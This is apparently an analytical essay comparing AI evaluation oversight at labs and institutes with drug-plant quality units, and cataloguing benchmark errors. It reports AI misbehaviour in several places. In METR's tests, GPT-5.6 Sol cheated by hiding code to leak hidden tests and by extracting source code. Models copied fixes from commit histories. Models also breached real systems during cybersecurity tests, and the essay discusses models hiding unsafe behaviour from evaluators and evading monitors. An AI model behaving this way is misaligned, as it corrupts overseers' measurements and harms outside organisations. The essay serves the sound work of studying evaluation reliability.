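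FDA also exempted exploratory studies, such as those that look for a suitable dose before the main study begins. An AI team could run unchecked evaluations every day during training and save the full check for results that it will use in a release decision. The team would have to label a run as exploratory before seeing the result. Otherwise it could dismiss a bad result as exploratory, or use a good one in the decision without a check. FDA limited such selection by requiring companies to submit their exploratory studies with their applications.

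However, a harness goes out of date in a way that a chemical test does not, because a new model may find a solution that the builder never considered. Navaie warns that advanced models may also hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so a harness that worked on last year's model may give a misleading result on this year's. The lab therefore needs a written rule for when to validate a harness again, for instance whenever a model solves tasks that no earlier model could. A drug laboratory doesn't have this extra work, but again it only changes the design.

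### Nobody inspects an AI lab's internal unit

A drug company that overrules its quality unit and sells a rejected batch breaks federal law. FDA also inspects laboratories that conduct animal studies. In 1981, it scheduled routine inspections every two years and gave those with significant violations 10 days to respond to its letter. The agency can disqualify a laboratory and exclude its studies, according to a guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs. Westgard QC's *Good Laboratory Practice versus CLIA* adds that laboratories risk steep fines and criminal prosecution.

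An internal checker at an AI lab has only the authority the company gives it, and the company can take that authority back. Professional custom also gives the checker little support. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave acceptably, and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This suggests independent checking is uncommon in the field, but the sample was a small pilot that he coded alone, and the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%.

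One reply is that a checker doesn't need legal backing to catch an honest mistake. The engineer at the imaginary company would have fixed the scoring code as soon as someone pointed out the fault. Even the GLP quality assurance unit has to work through management, and FDA did not routinely inspect its audit reports. An AI lab could also publish a signed statement with every evaluation, as the unit does with its studies, saying what the checker examined and when. A lab that ignored its checker would then have to leave out the statement or publish a false one.

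The reply is much weaker when the checker rejects a result that the company needs for a launch on Friday. Managers can overrule the checker, and people outside the company may never find out. In a drug plant, an inspector could find the rejection in the records, and the company would face legal consequences. This objection therefore defeats the analogy as a reason for the public to trust an AI lab's results, although an internal checker would still help a company that wants to find its own errors. Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues, but that requirement alone does not stop managers from overruling the checker.

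## Who builds, runs and vouches for evaluations in AI labs and safety institutes today?

Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, each build evaluations, run them and vouch for the results. It is harder to show that a single team within either organisation does all three, because outsiders rarely learn which employees wrote the scoring code or whether anyone else read it.

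Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. But a company may have checks it never writes about, such as an engineer who reads all its scoring code. Conversely, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, caution that companies may not do what their documents promise.

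The table compares three pieces of work. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic regularly assesses how dangerous its models are. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research is led by its model Claude. METR's task-length tests estimate how long a task an AI model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. "Not specified" means that Anthropic's policy names nobody for the job, though someone may well be doing it.

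| Role | Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | METR's task-length tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the tasks and scoring | Not specified | Anthropic, with another organisation's rating scale | METR |
| Runs the evaluation | Anthropic's staff, and outside parties for some evaluations | One Claude model studies the tasks and another rates them | METR |
| Reviews the harness | Colleagues look for weak methods, but the policy does not require them to open the scoring code | Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor it | Hired programmers do the tasks, which tests part of the harness |
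| Approves the conclusion | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | METR |
| Can stop a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody, as it is not a release test | Nobody at METR |

Two organisations are too few to show how common this arrangement is. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the government institutes may divide the work differently.

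### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models' dangerous abilities, the evaluations used to assess them, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks.

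The approval process has four steps. First, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Second, the company asks other staff for feedback, particularly on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and usually also asks some trusted outsiders. Third, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report and the feedback and decide whether the assessment is adequate. Finally, they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

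If the company with the faulty server test followed these steps, its experts would write in the draft that the model solved 4% of the tasks. In the second step, a colleague might ask how anyone knows the scoring code works, and the engineer would explain that it accepted "abc123". The colleague would find the fault only by then asking for the 50 real strings and trying them. Anthropic's policy is broad enough to cover that request but doesn't require it. It also doesn't specify who gives the feedback, or whether they can have worked on the evaluations themselves.

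The people who give feedback also can't reject anything. Only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can. The officer looks a little like a drug company's head of quality, since the job includes approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and making sure the policy has enough resources. But the chief executive also runs the business that wants to release the model, and the policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree, whereas in a drug plant the quality unit's rejection would stand.

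The board and the trust normally hear about the decision after the executives have made it. But they must approve the report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. This exception is sensible, because a company under commercial pressure could easily convince itself of that argument. It wouldn't help with a broken scorer, because directors who read a report containing a false figure of 4% have no particular reason to doubt it.

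Anthropic also doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release. When it launches a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis. The four steps are written for the Risk Reports, so they aren't a release procedure for each model like the one for each batch of tablets.

At least 200 employees also receive the final report without redactions, and staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, staff can send it to a board member. These measures help an employee who already knows that a scorer is broken, but they don't assign anyone to check for broken scorers.

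About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Like a toxicology laboratory's quality assurance unit, the reviewer could confirm that the imaginary company's draft went through all four steps without discovering that the scoring code was broken.

At least one of Anthropic's internal reviews has looked further into the harness. In an October 2024 self-review, available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged that it was unlikely to have missed much. It may have been right, but it had run the evaluations, found the problem and decided how much it mattered, all by itself.

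### When an outside reviewer sees the method

Anthropic has shown METR material that it does not make public. It began doing so in a pilot, sharing redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's report argued that the risk of two Claude models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found the evidence generally clear.

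METR (2026) was much more critical of the part of the February 2026 Risk Report on AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the report's evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR had also found in its own research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

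METR examined how Anthropic had built its survey, the measuring instrument, which makes this a good example of a reviewer checking a harness as well as its results. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence that Anthropic had kept from the public includes the list of survey questions, details of how the company followed up with participants, and some results from internal monitoring for faster research.

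The same evidence included an internal review of the report, so Anthropic carried out its second step for at least this report. Outside readers can't tell from this whether the internal reviewers had also objected to the survey. Knowing that would show how good the company's own checking is.

METR could criticise the report but couldn't reject it. METR published its criticism on May 8, about three months after the month in the report's title. Under the current policy, a formal outside reviewer receives a report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and has 30 days to comment. The executives have normally approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board sees a report, which would make the reviews easier to act on.

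The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research to the degree defined in the policy and has redactions that hide information a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewer. That gives a body other than management a way to start a check, although the trust would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

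In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports because they make Anthropic more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. That seems fair. METR's review of the survey shows that outsiders can criticise the method, but only to the extent that Anthropic gives them access to it.

### Review bodies at other AI companies

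Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, three companies scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight scored 0%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

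Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who had the final decision, or a veto, on major steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell who can stop a release. A score of 0% means only that the researchers found no commitment in the framework, and the company may still employ internal auditors. The study dates from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

OpenAI has two review bodies with different powers. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI staff. Under the company's April 2025 framework, the group reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. The other body is the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board. In September 2024, OpenAI said this committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

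The committee's power to delay resembles a quality unit's power to reject, but the committee can use it only on problems it hears about. If the advisory group reads a report that gives the model's success rate as 4% and passes the figure on, neither body has a reason to act. To check the figure, someone in the group would have to ask for the scoring code or a test on known answers. A framework that assigns the group a report to review doesn't show whether anyone makes such requests.

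For Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 models in 2025, Google described safety evaluations by people outside the model development team, and an internal council reviewed safety assessments. Separating testers from developers doesn't by itself show that anyone other than an evaluation's builder has checked the evaluation.

### Independent evaluators who use their own tools

METR and the safety institutes don't sell the models they test, so they have less reason than a developer to want a low score, but they can make the same mistakes in an evaluation harness.

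The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, created Inspect, an open-source toolkit for building and running evaluations, and uses it for its own tests. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it used public tests and private ones it had built with partners. Both institutes are independent of the developers, but if an institute's engineer forgot the capital letters, the institute would publish the false 4% under a government's name, and readers might trust it more than a company's figure.

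METR is in a similar position. METR (2025) describes building its own tools to measure capabilities and using that work to inform how companies and governments manage risk. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for this work, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. A company therefore can't threaten to withhold a fee after a bad review, but it could still withdraw METR's access, and METR would then struggle to test unreleased models.

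METR's task-length tests include a quality step that many evaluations could copy. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR hired programmers to do its tasks and timed them instead of guessing how long the work would take. The programmers took about eight hours to do one task, which was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing specialised code for graphics chips.

The timing lets METR compare models with very different abilities on a common scale. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could complete only tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours, roughly 5,400 times as long.

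Watching people do the tasks can also test the harness. If a programmer finishes a task using only the written instructions, the task is possible and the instructions are probably clear enough. Evaluators can then run the programmer's correct answer through the scoring code, which would almost certainly have exposed the fault in the imaginary company's harness.

This step won't reveal that the scorer also accepts wrong answers unless someone submits them on purpose. It also makes the result depend on whom the evaluators hire. If their programmers work at half the speed of a typical engineer, a one-hour task is recorded as taking two, and every model appears able to handle tasks twice as long as it really can. Timing one person once on an eight-hour task also costs a day's wages.

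The institutes have published shared advice on scoring and preregistration through their international network, but this advice doesn't show who checked a particular test. A published result would be easier to trust if the institute named the person who approved the scoring code and confirmed that someone else wrote it.

Neither METR nor these two institutes can order a developer to hold back a model. They can publish their findings or warn the developer privately, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

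### The R&D Automation Index: one company in every role

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how far Claude has taken over the work of building its successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to inform the public about the speed of AI development. The main result was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

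The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put none of its work at AL5.

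IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, describes how the company made the index. Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its work records, messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

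Anthropic therefore built the harness, supplied the data, published the result, and used its own product to do the research and the marking. The company is also the subject of the measurement, much like a drug company testing its tablets with an instrument that is another of its products. The only clear outside contribution is Epoch AI's scale, and Anthropic still had to decide how to apply it.

The separate judge helps a little, because the model that investigated a task doesn't grade its own research. But two Claude models may well share the same habits. If the first takes a confident message like "Claude handled the whole thing" at face value, the second may too. A checker would also want to know whether the judge saw the original records or only the first model's summary, because a judge that sees only the summary can't detect what was left out.

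Small differences in judgement could change the headline figure a lot. The judge placed 26% of the work at AL4 and more than 90% at AL3 or above, so more than 64% was at AL3. If the judge had been slightly more generous and moved a tenth of that AL3 work up one level, the headline figure would have been about 32%. The line between "close human direction" and "supervision" is vague enough for two careful people to disagree about that many tasks.

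Someone also had to decide how much each category of work should count. If every category counts equally, one that covers five minor tasks affects the index as much as one that covers 500. The comparison with February is difficult too, because the task list comes from July. Someone has to judge how staff were doing the same tasks five months earlier and decide how to handle tasks that had disappeared by July. The increase from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for these choices to explain, but they could easily move the 26% figure by several points.

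Anthropic could check Claude's ratings by picking, say, 200 tasks at random and asking the staff who did them to rate each one without seeing Claude's rating. If Claude put 60 of the tasks at AL4 and the staff put 40 there, Claude's count would be 1.5 times theirs. Correcting the whole index by that ratio would reduce 26% to about 17%.

Staff ratings aren't a perfect standard either, as METR's criticism of the survey suggests. People may forget how much help they had, or may not want to admit that a machine did most of their work. A set of tasks with complete logs would be a better reference because it would show exactly what the researcher typed and what Claude did afterwards, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as leading.

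It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would want the number to be high or low. A high number would make Claude look capable and support the chief executive's call to slow the development of frontier AI, but it would also bring the company closer to the point where its own policy recommends much stronger safeguards. Its motives are therefore less worrying here than its method, particularly the chance that Claude misjudges work done by Claude.

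Anthropic has acknowledged this problem. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods among the difficulties. For a future in which models can automate research, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends very high standards of evidence, because AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and could manipulate it. The index already depends on AI for this kind of analysis.

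At the same time, the company published figures on its monitoring of AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent around 50 of the most urgent to people. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behaviour. To find out which, someone would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor stops.

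Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other labs could produce the same index from their own data and have third parties validate it. Anthropic also plans to let embedded evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these measures.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, rather than how many tasks Claude leads. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without speeding up the research much if the slowest parts still needed people.

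METR had a high level of access for this assessment and could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help competitors move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it.

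## Which evaluation errors would a separate checker catch?

Between February and July 2026, OpenAI, Epoch AI and METR published corrections to several of the best-known AI evaluations. Most of them measure skill at coding or mathematics, not the ability to do harm. But OpenAI uses such results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. An error in one can therefore affect whether OpenAI releases a model.

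SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro use hidden tests to grade a model's changes to the code of a real software project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the February audit of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the July audit of SWE-bench Pro. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the corrections that Epoch AI made in June.

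METR reports a time horizon for each model it tests, usually the length of task the model can complete half the time. In March, METR (2026) explained a mistake in the statistics behind its time horizons. In June, METR (2026) published three very different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

| Evaluation | Builder | Who found the fault | How long it stood | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, from an older public test | OpenAI | 18 months | Flaws in at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems |
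| SWE-bench Pro | Scale AI | OpenAI | About five months after OpenAI recommended it, and longer in total | About 30% of 731 tasks broken |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | Over 15 months for most problems, over 11 for the hardest | Errors in 42% of 350 problems |
| Time-horizon statistics | METR | Not stated, but METR made the correction | Not stated | Recent values fell by up to 20% |
| Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | METR | METR noticed before publishing | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |

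An evaluation can go wrong in the task, for example through a missing instruction or a wrong answer in the key. It can also go wrong in the scoring, when the grader misjudges an answer; in the environment, meaning the machines on which the model works; or in the analysis, when people turn passes and fails into a published number. A quality unit could act on any of these faults by refusing to approve the protocol, reviewing the records after the run, or rejecting the result.

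### Task faults

Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that someone reported in a software project and a programmer then fixed. The benchmark's builders turned the report into a prompt and the programmer's tests into the grader, but the report and the tests don't always match. One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a change that dealt with three separate issues in one function. The prompt describes only one of them, while the tests check all three. OpenAI saw models correctly fix the issue described in the prompt and still fail the tests.

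OpenAI found this mismatch in 26 of the 138 problems (18.8%). It first called the fault "wide tests", but by July it was calling it "underspecified prompts", a term that attributes the fault to the task.

A checker who compared each prompt with its tests before approving the benchmark might have caught the mismatch. However, OpenAI had already tried something very similar. In 2024, it had software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench for unclear prompts and unfair tests, with three engineers independently checking each problem. OpenAI kept 500 problems, and at least 82 of those, about one in six, turned out to be flawed.

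That is a poor result for approval beforehand. The reviewers were experts, they worked separately, and they knew what to look for.

The later audit had a record of a strong model's attempts, which the first review lacked. OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its o3 model did not consistently solve them over 64 runs. At least six engineers then reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. The audit had both more reviewers and better records, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But when a capable model repeatedly makes the fix the prompt describes and still fails the tests, a reviewer has good reason to check them.

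OpenAI could probably have done its audit sooner. The update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists o3 in April 2025, ten months before OpenAI published the audit.

FrontierMath is a harder case, because few people can tell whether its problems are sound. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI completed the main set of 300 problems in February 2025 and the 50 hardest in June 2025. In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If every fatal error made the grader reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%.

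After people checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up the 42%. The rise from a third to 42% may mean that the AI review missed errors, or that the final count includes less serious errors.

An ordinary internal reviewer could not have found these errors by reading the problems, because a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A checker could have hired mathematicians to solve ten problems chosen at random, just as a drug company's quality unit can use outside laboratories. If 42% of the problems contain errors, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. Even if the mathematicians noticed only half of the errors, they would have had about a 91% chance of noticing at least one. Checking ten problems would have been enough to refuse approval, though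 not to repair the set.

A task can also become faulty after its builder has finished it. The SWE-bench Verified problems and their solutions are public, so developers may train their models on them. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited parts of a problem's description and fix when given only the problem's ID.

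A reviewer in August 2024 could have predicted this risk because the problems came from public projects. But confirming it required models that did not exist yet. OpenAI's staff also can't normally search Google's or Anthropic's training data, so they can only prompt the finished models.

OpenAI's first clue came from its own records, which showed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems OpenAI had judged almost impossible because their tests demanded things the prompt did not mention. These problems had accidentally served the same purpose as the laboratory's tablet made only of filler. A checker could require every harness to include a few impossible tasks and reject any result in which the model passes them.

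### Scoring faults

The most common fault in the February audit was tests that accept only one way of writing a correct solution, which affected 35.5% of the 138 problems. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the prompt. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails with an import error.

Giving the grader known correct answers would have exposed the imaginary company's capital-letter fault, but it would not work here, because the known correct solution contains "get_annotation". SWE-bench's builders had in fact chosen tests that fail on the original code and pass with the programmer's fix.

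Someone who has not seen the tests has to write a new solution from the prompt alone to expose this fault before a run. A checker could make that an acceptance criterion, at least for a sample of tasks. It takes a programmer's time but no rare knowledge.

Reviewing the records would probably have worked too. The import errors appear in the test output, so a reviewer who opened 20 failed attempts on such problems would have had a good chance of seeing several. The reviewer would have to read the attempts, though, because the overall score doesn't show why they failed.

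Graders can also accept work they should reject. In SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found tests that check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI's AI agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and human engineers put 9.4%. OpenAI's February audit was unlikely to find such tests because it examined only problems that a model often failed.

SWE-bench Pro also shows how a faulty test can gain a good reputation. Scale AI released it as a harder successor to the original design. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, then adopted it for a public dashboard. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says the change gives a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

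OpenAI had just found flawed tests and leaked solutions in the old benchmark. Its February report describes a check of SWE-bench Pro for leaked solutions, but no comparable review of the tests, which OpenAI carried out later. In that review, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

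Here OpenAI was relying on another company's test, much like a drug company that has to validate a supplier's results. A checker with authority over new harnesses could have refused to approve SWE-bench Pro in February until someone had audited its tests in the same way as the old ones. The audit would have required no new expertise, since OpenAI had just done one on a closely related benchmark.

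A checker's power to reject results would have mattered while companies were still advertising their scores. In the six months before the audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. If the 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve honestly, the highest possible honest score was 83.6%, which left almost no room to distinguish a good model from a better one. OpenAI eventually stopped reporting the scores, but this was more like a drug recall than a rejection because the results were already in use.

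### Environment faults

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, found a different problem with SWE-bench Pro. It dropped the test before OpenAI's July audit because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A commit history records the changes programmers have made to the code, so it can contain the fix a task asks for.

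An outsider with no authority over the benchmark found this fault. A checker with access to the transcripts could have found it too, because they would show a model reading an old log and pasting in the answer. A checker could also have searched the test environment for the fix before the first run.

GPT-5.6 Sol exploited less obvious flaws in its evaluation tasks. METR reports that in one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task forbids. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software.

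Before approving an environment, a checker could ask a security specialist to spend a day trying to cheat. That would close some loopholes, but a strong model makes many attempts and may find one that the specialist missed. METR therefore also relies on reviewing the records. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to flag suspicious runs, and several people then check those runs before anyone changes a score, but a cheat that nobody flags still counts as a success.

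In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations with misconfigured test environments. Reviewing the records and rejecting the result afterwards can't prevent this kind of harm, because it happens during the run. A checker would have to approve the environment before the model gets access, and could test it by trying to reach an outside server from inside. Whether that test would have exposed Anthropic's faults depends on how the environments were misconfigured.

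### Analysis choices

METR's time-horizon suite contains about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. For each model, METR fits a curve to the passes and fails. In its formula, the chance that a model completes a task is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a 12-hour task and an 80% chance on a three-hour task.

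Until March 3, 2026, METR's software chose the values of h and β by scoring how well they fitted the data and subtracting a penalty that grew with β², which favoured shallower curves. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, deliberately, but METR describes its use here as a mistake. A strong model passes most of the tasks, and no task is longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to determine the far end of its curve. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the model's time horizon look longer than it should.

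A reviewer who looked only at the results would probably not have noticed an error of 20%, because the choice of tasks alone often makes METR's estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

Approving the analysis code beforehand would have been more promising. A statistician could invent a model with a known time horizon of ten hours, generate passes and fails for it, run the code on them, and repeat this a thousand times. If the average estimate is 11 or 12 hours, the code is biased. This is like giving the laboratory a sample with exactly 100 milligrams of painkiller. The test requires statistical skill but no outside data, and METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so people outside METR could have tried it too.

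A checker might also require that a model's score never falls when its performance improves. METR's method did not meet that condition even after the correction. When a METR researcher treated Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it reached a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

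This is a weakness of the method, not a coding error, and other reasonable methods have their own weaknesses. METR found that alternative curves lower the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public tasks about AI research. In January, one of the method's main authors had already warned in a METR post (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

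A checker can't say which of these choices is correct, but can insist that the team choose before it sees the results and report how much the answer changes under the alternatives. METR published the alternatives even though no outsider forced it to.

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how it scores attempts that involved cheating. Its standard rule counts them as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them raises the estimate to 71 hours, but the interval then runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks have no data left. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, about 24 times the standard figure.

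METR had its rule before it tested the model, so it couldn't be accused of picking the number it liked. But the rule can't show what the model would have done if cheating had been impossible. The model may have been able to honestly solve some of the tasks where METR marked its attempts as failures. To find out, METR would have to remove the ways to cheat and run those tasks again.

METR in effect used all three powers on its own work when it set the scoring rule, reviewed the records, and then said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but a separate checker would have had good reason to ask who had verified OpenAI's scores.

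### Errors that nobody has published

These cases can't show how often evaluations go wrong, because they include only errors that someone found and made public. A company that discovers a broken grader in an internal test may fix it quietly, and a company that never looks for errors has none to publish. An organisation with many published errors may be more careful or more open than others.

The audits were selective too. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% flaw rate applies only to those problems and not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. For the full benchmark, the audit supports a minimum of 82 flawed problems out of 500, or 16.4%. In SWE-bench Pro, the deeper reviews covered only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so the count excludes any faults among the other 445.

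The builders of these evaluations found several of the errors themselves. OpenAI audited its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reviewed its own FrontierMath, and METR questioned its own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. One objection to separate checkers is therefore that a company might not need them if builders can find the errors.

The objection has some force, particularly for METR, which recognised the problem before it published anything. In the other two cases, the faults remained for 11 to 18 months while people used the scores. OpenAI also brought in new reviewers to find faults. An organisation that asks engineers who didn't build a test to review it has already adopted part of the separation that a quality unit provides.

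The sample probably also makes builders look better at finding their own mistakes than they are. An error that builders miss becomes public only if an outsider finds it, and outsiders can't see most internal evaluations. They could study SWE-bench Pro because anyone can download its public tasks, but they have no such access to a private test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed, to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. Many of the flaws it found made its models look worse than they were, so it had a commercial reason to keep looking for them. A company whose model scores a reassuring 4% on a test for a dangerous ability has no such reason, and the published cases provide the least evidence about what builders would find without a checker in that situation.

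A fairer estimate would need a random sample of the evaluations that companies have cited in release decisions, including private ones. Outside reviewers would audit every one and publish the results even when they found nothing wrong. They would also have to record which errors the builders already knew about. Otherwise the study would measure how common errors are, but not how many a separate checker would catch that the builders had missed.

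## How well has independent checking worked in drug plants and other industries?

The strongest evidence for independent checking comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India. American drug plants have had compulsory quality units for decades, so nobody can compare them with similar plants that have none. Spacecraft engineers and banks also separate checkers from the people whose work they check, but it is hard to measure how much this helps.

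### What FDA's citation counts measure

In a drug plant, the checker is a department of the company, with the final say over each batch. FDA investigators list the problems they find during an inspection on a Form 483, along with the regulations the company may have violated. In fiscal year 2024, they cited section 211.22(d) 184 times, more than any other drug manufacturing rule, according to RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports*. The second most cited violation, failing to investigate discrepancies, came up 116 times. For fiscal year 2025, GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations* lists 243 citations of 211.22(d), 8.6% of the 2,837 drug citations.

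These figures don't necessarily mean that quality units often fail. Paragraph (d) requires a company to put the unit's procedures in writing and follow them, so a citation could mean that managers ignored the unit or that a competent unit was working from an incomplete manual. A citation of paragraph (a) can reveal more about the unit's power. For example, FDA cited a plant in Medley, Florida, under 211.22(a) after a July 2025 inspection because its quality unit lacked authority to review records and investigate errors, according to RegDataLab, a site that republishes FDA data.

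The 32% rise between the two years doesn't show that quality units got worse either. Investigators may have written more citations overall, since citations for failing to investigate discrepancies rose by 41% and those for missing production procedures rose by 49%. Different compilers also produced the two years' figures, and small differences in how they counted could matter.

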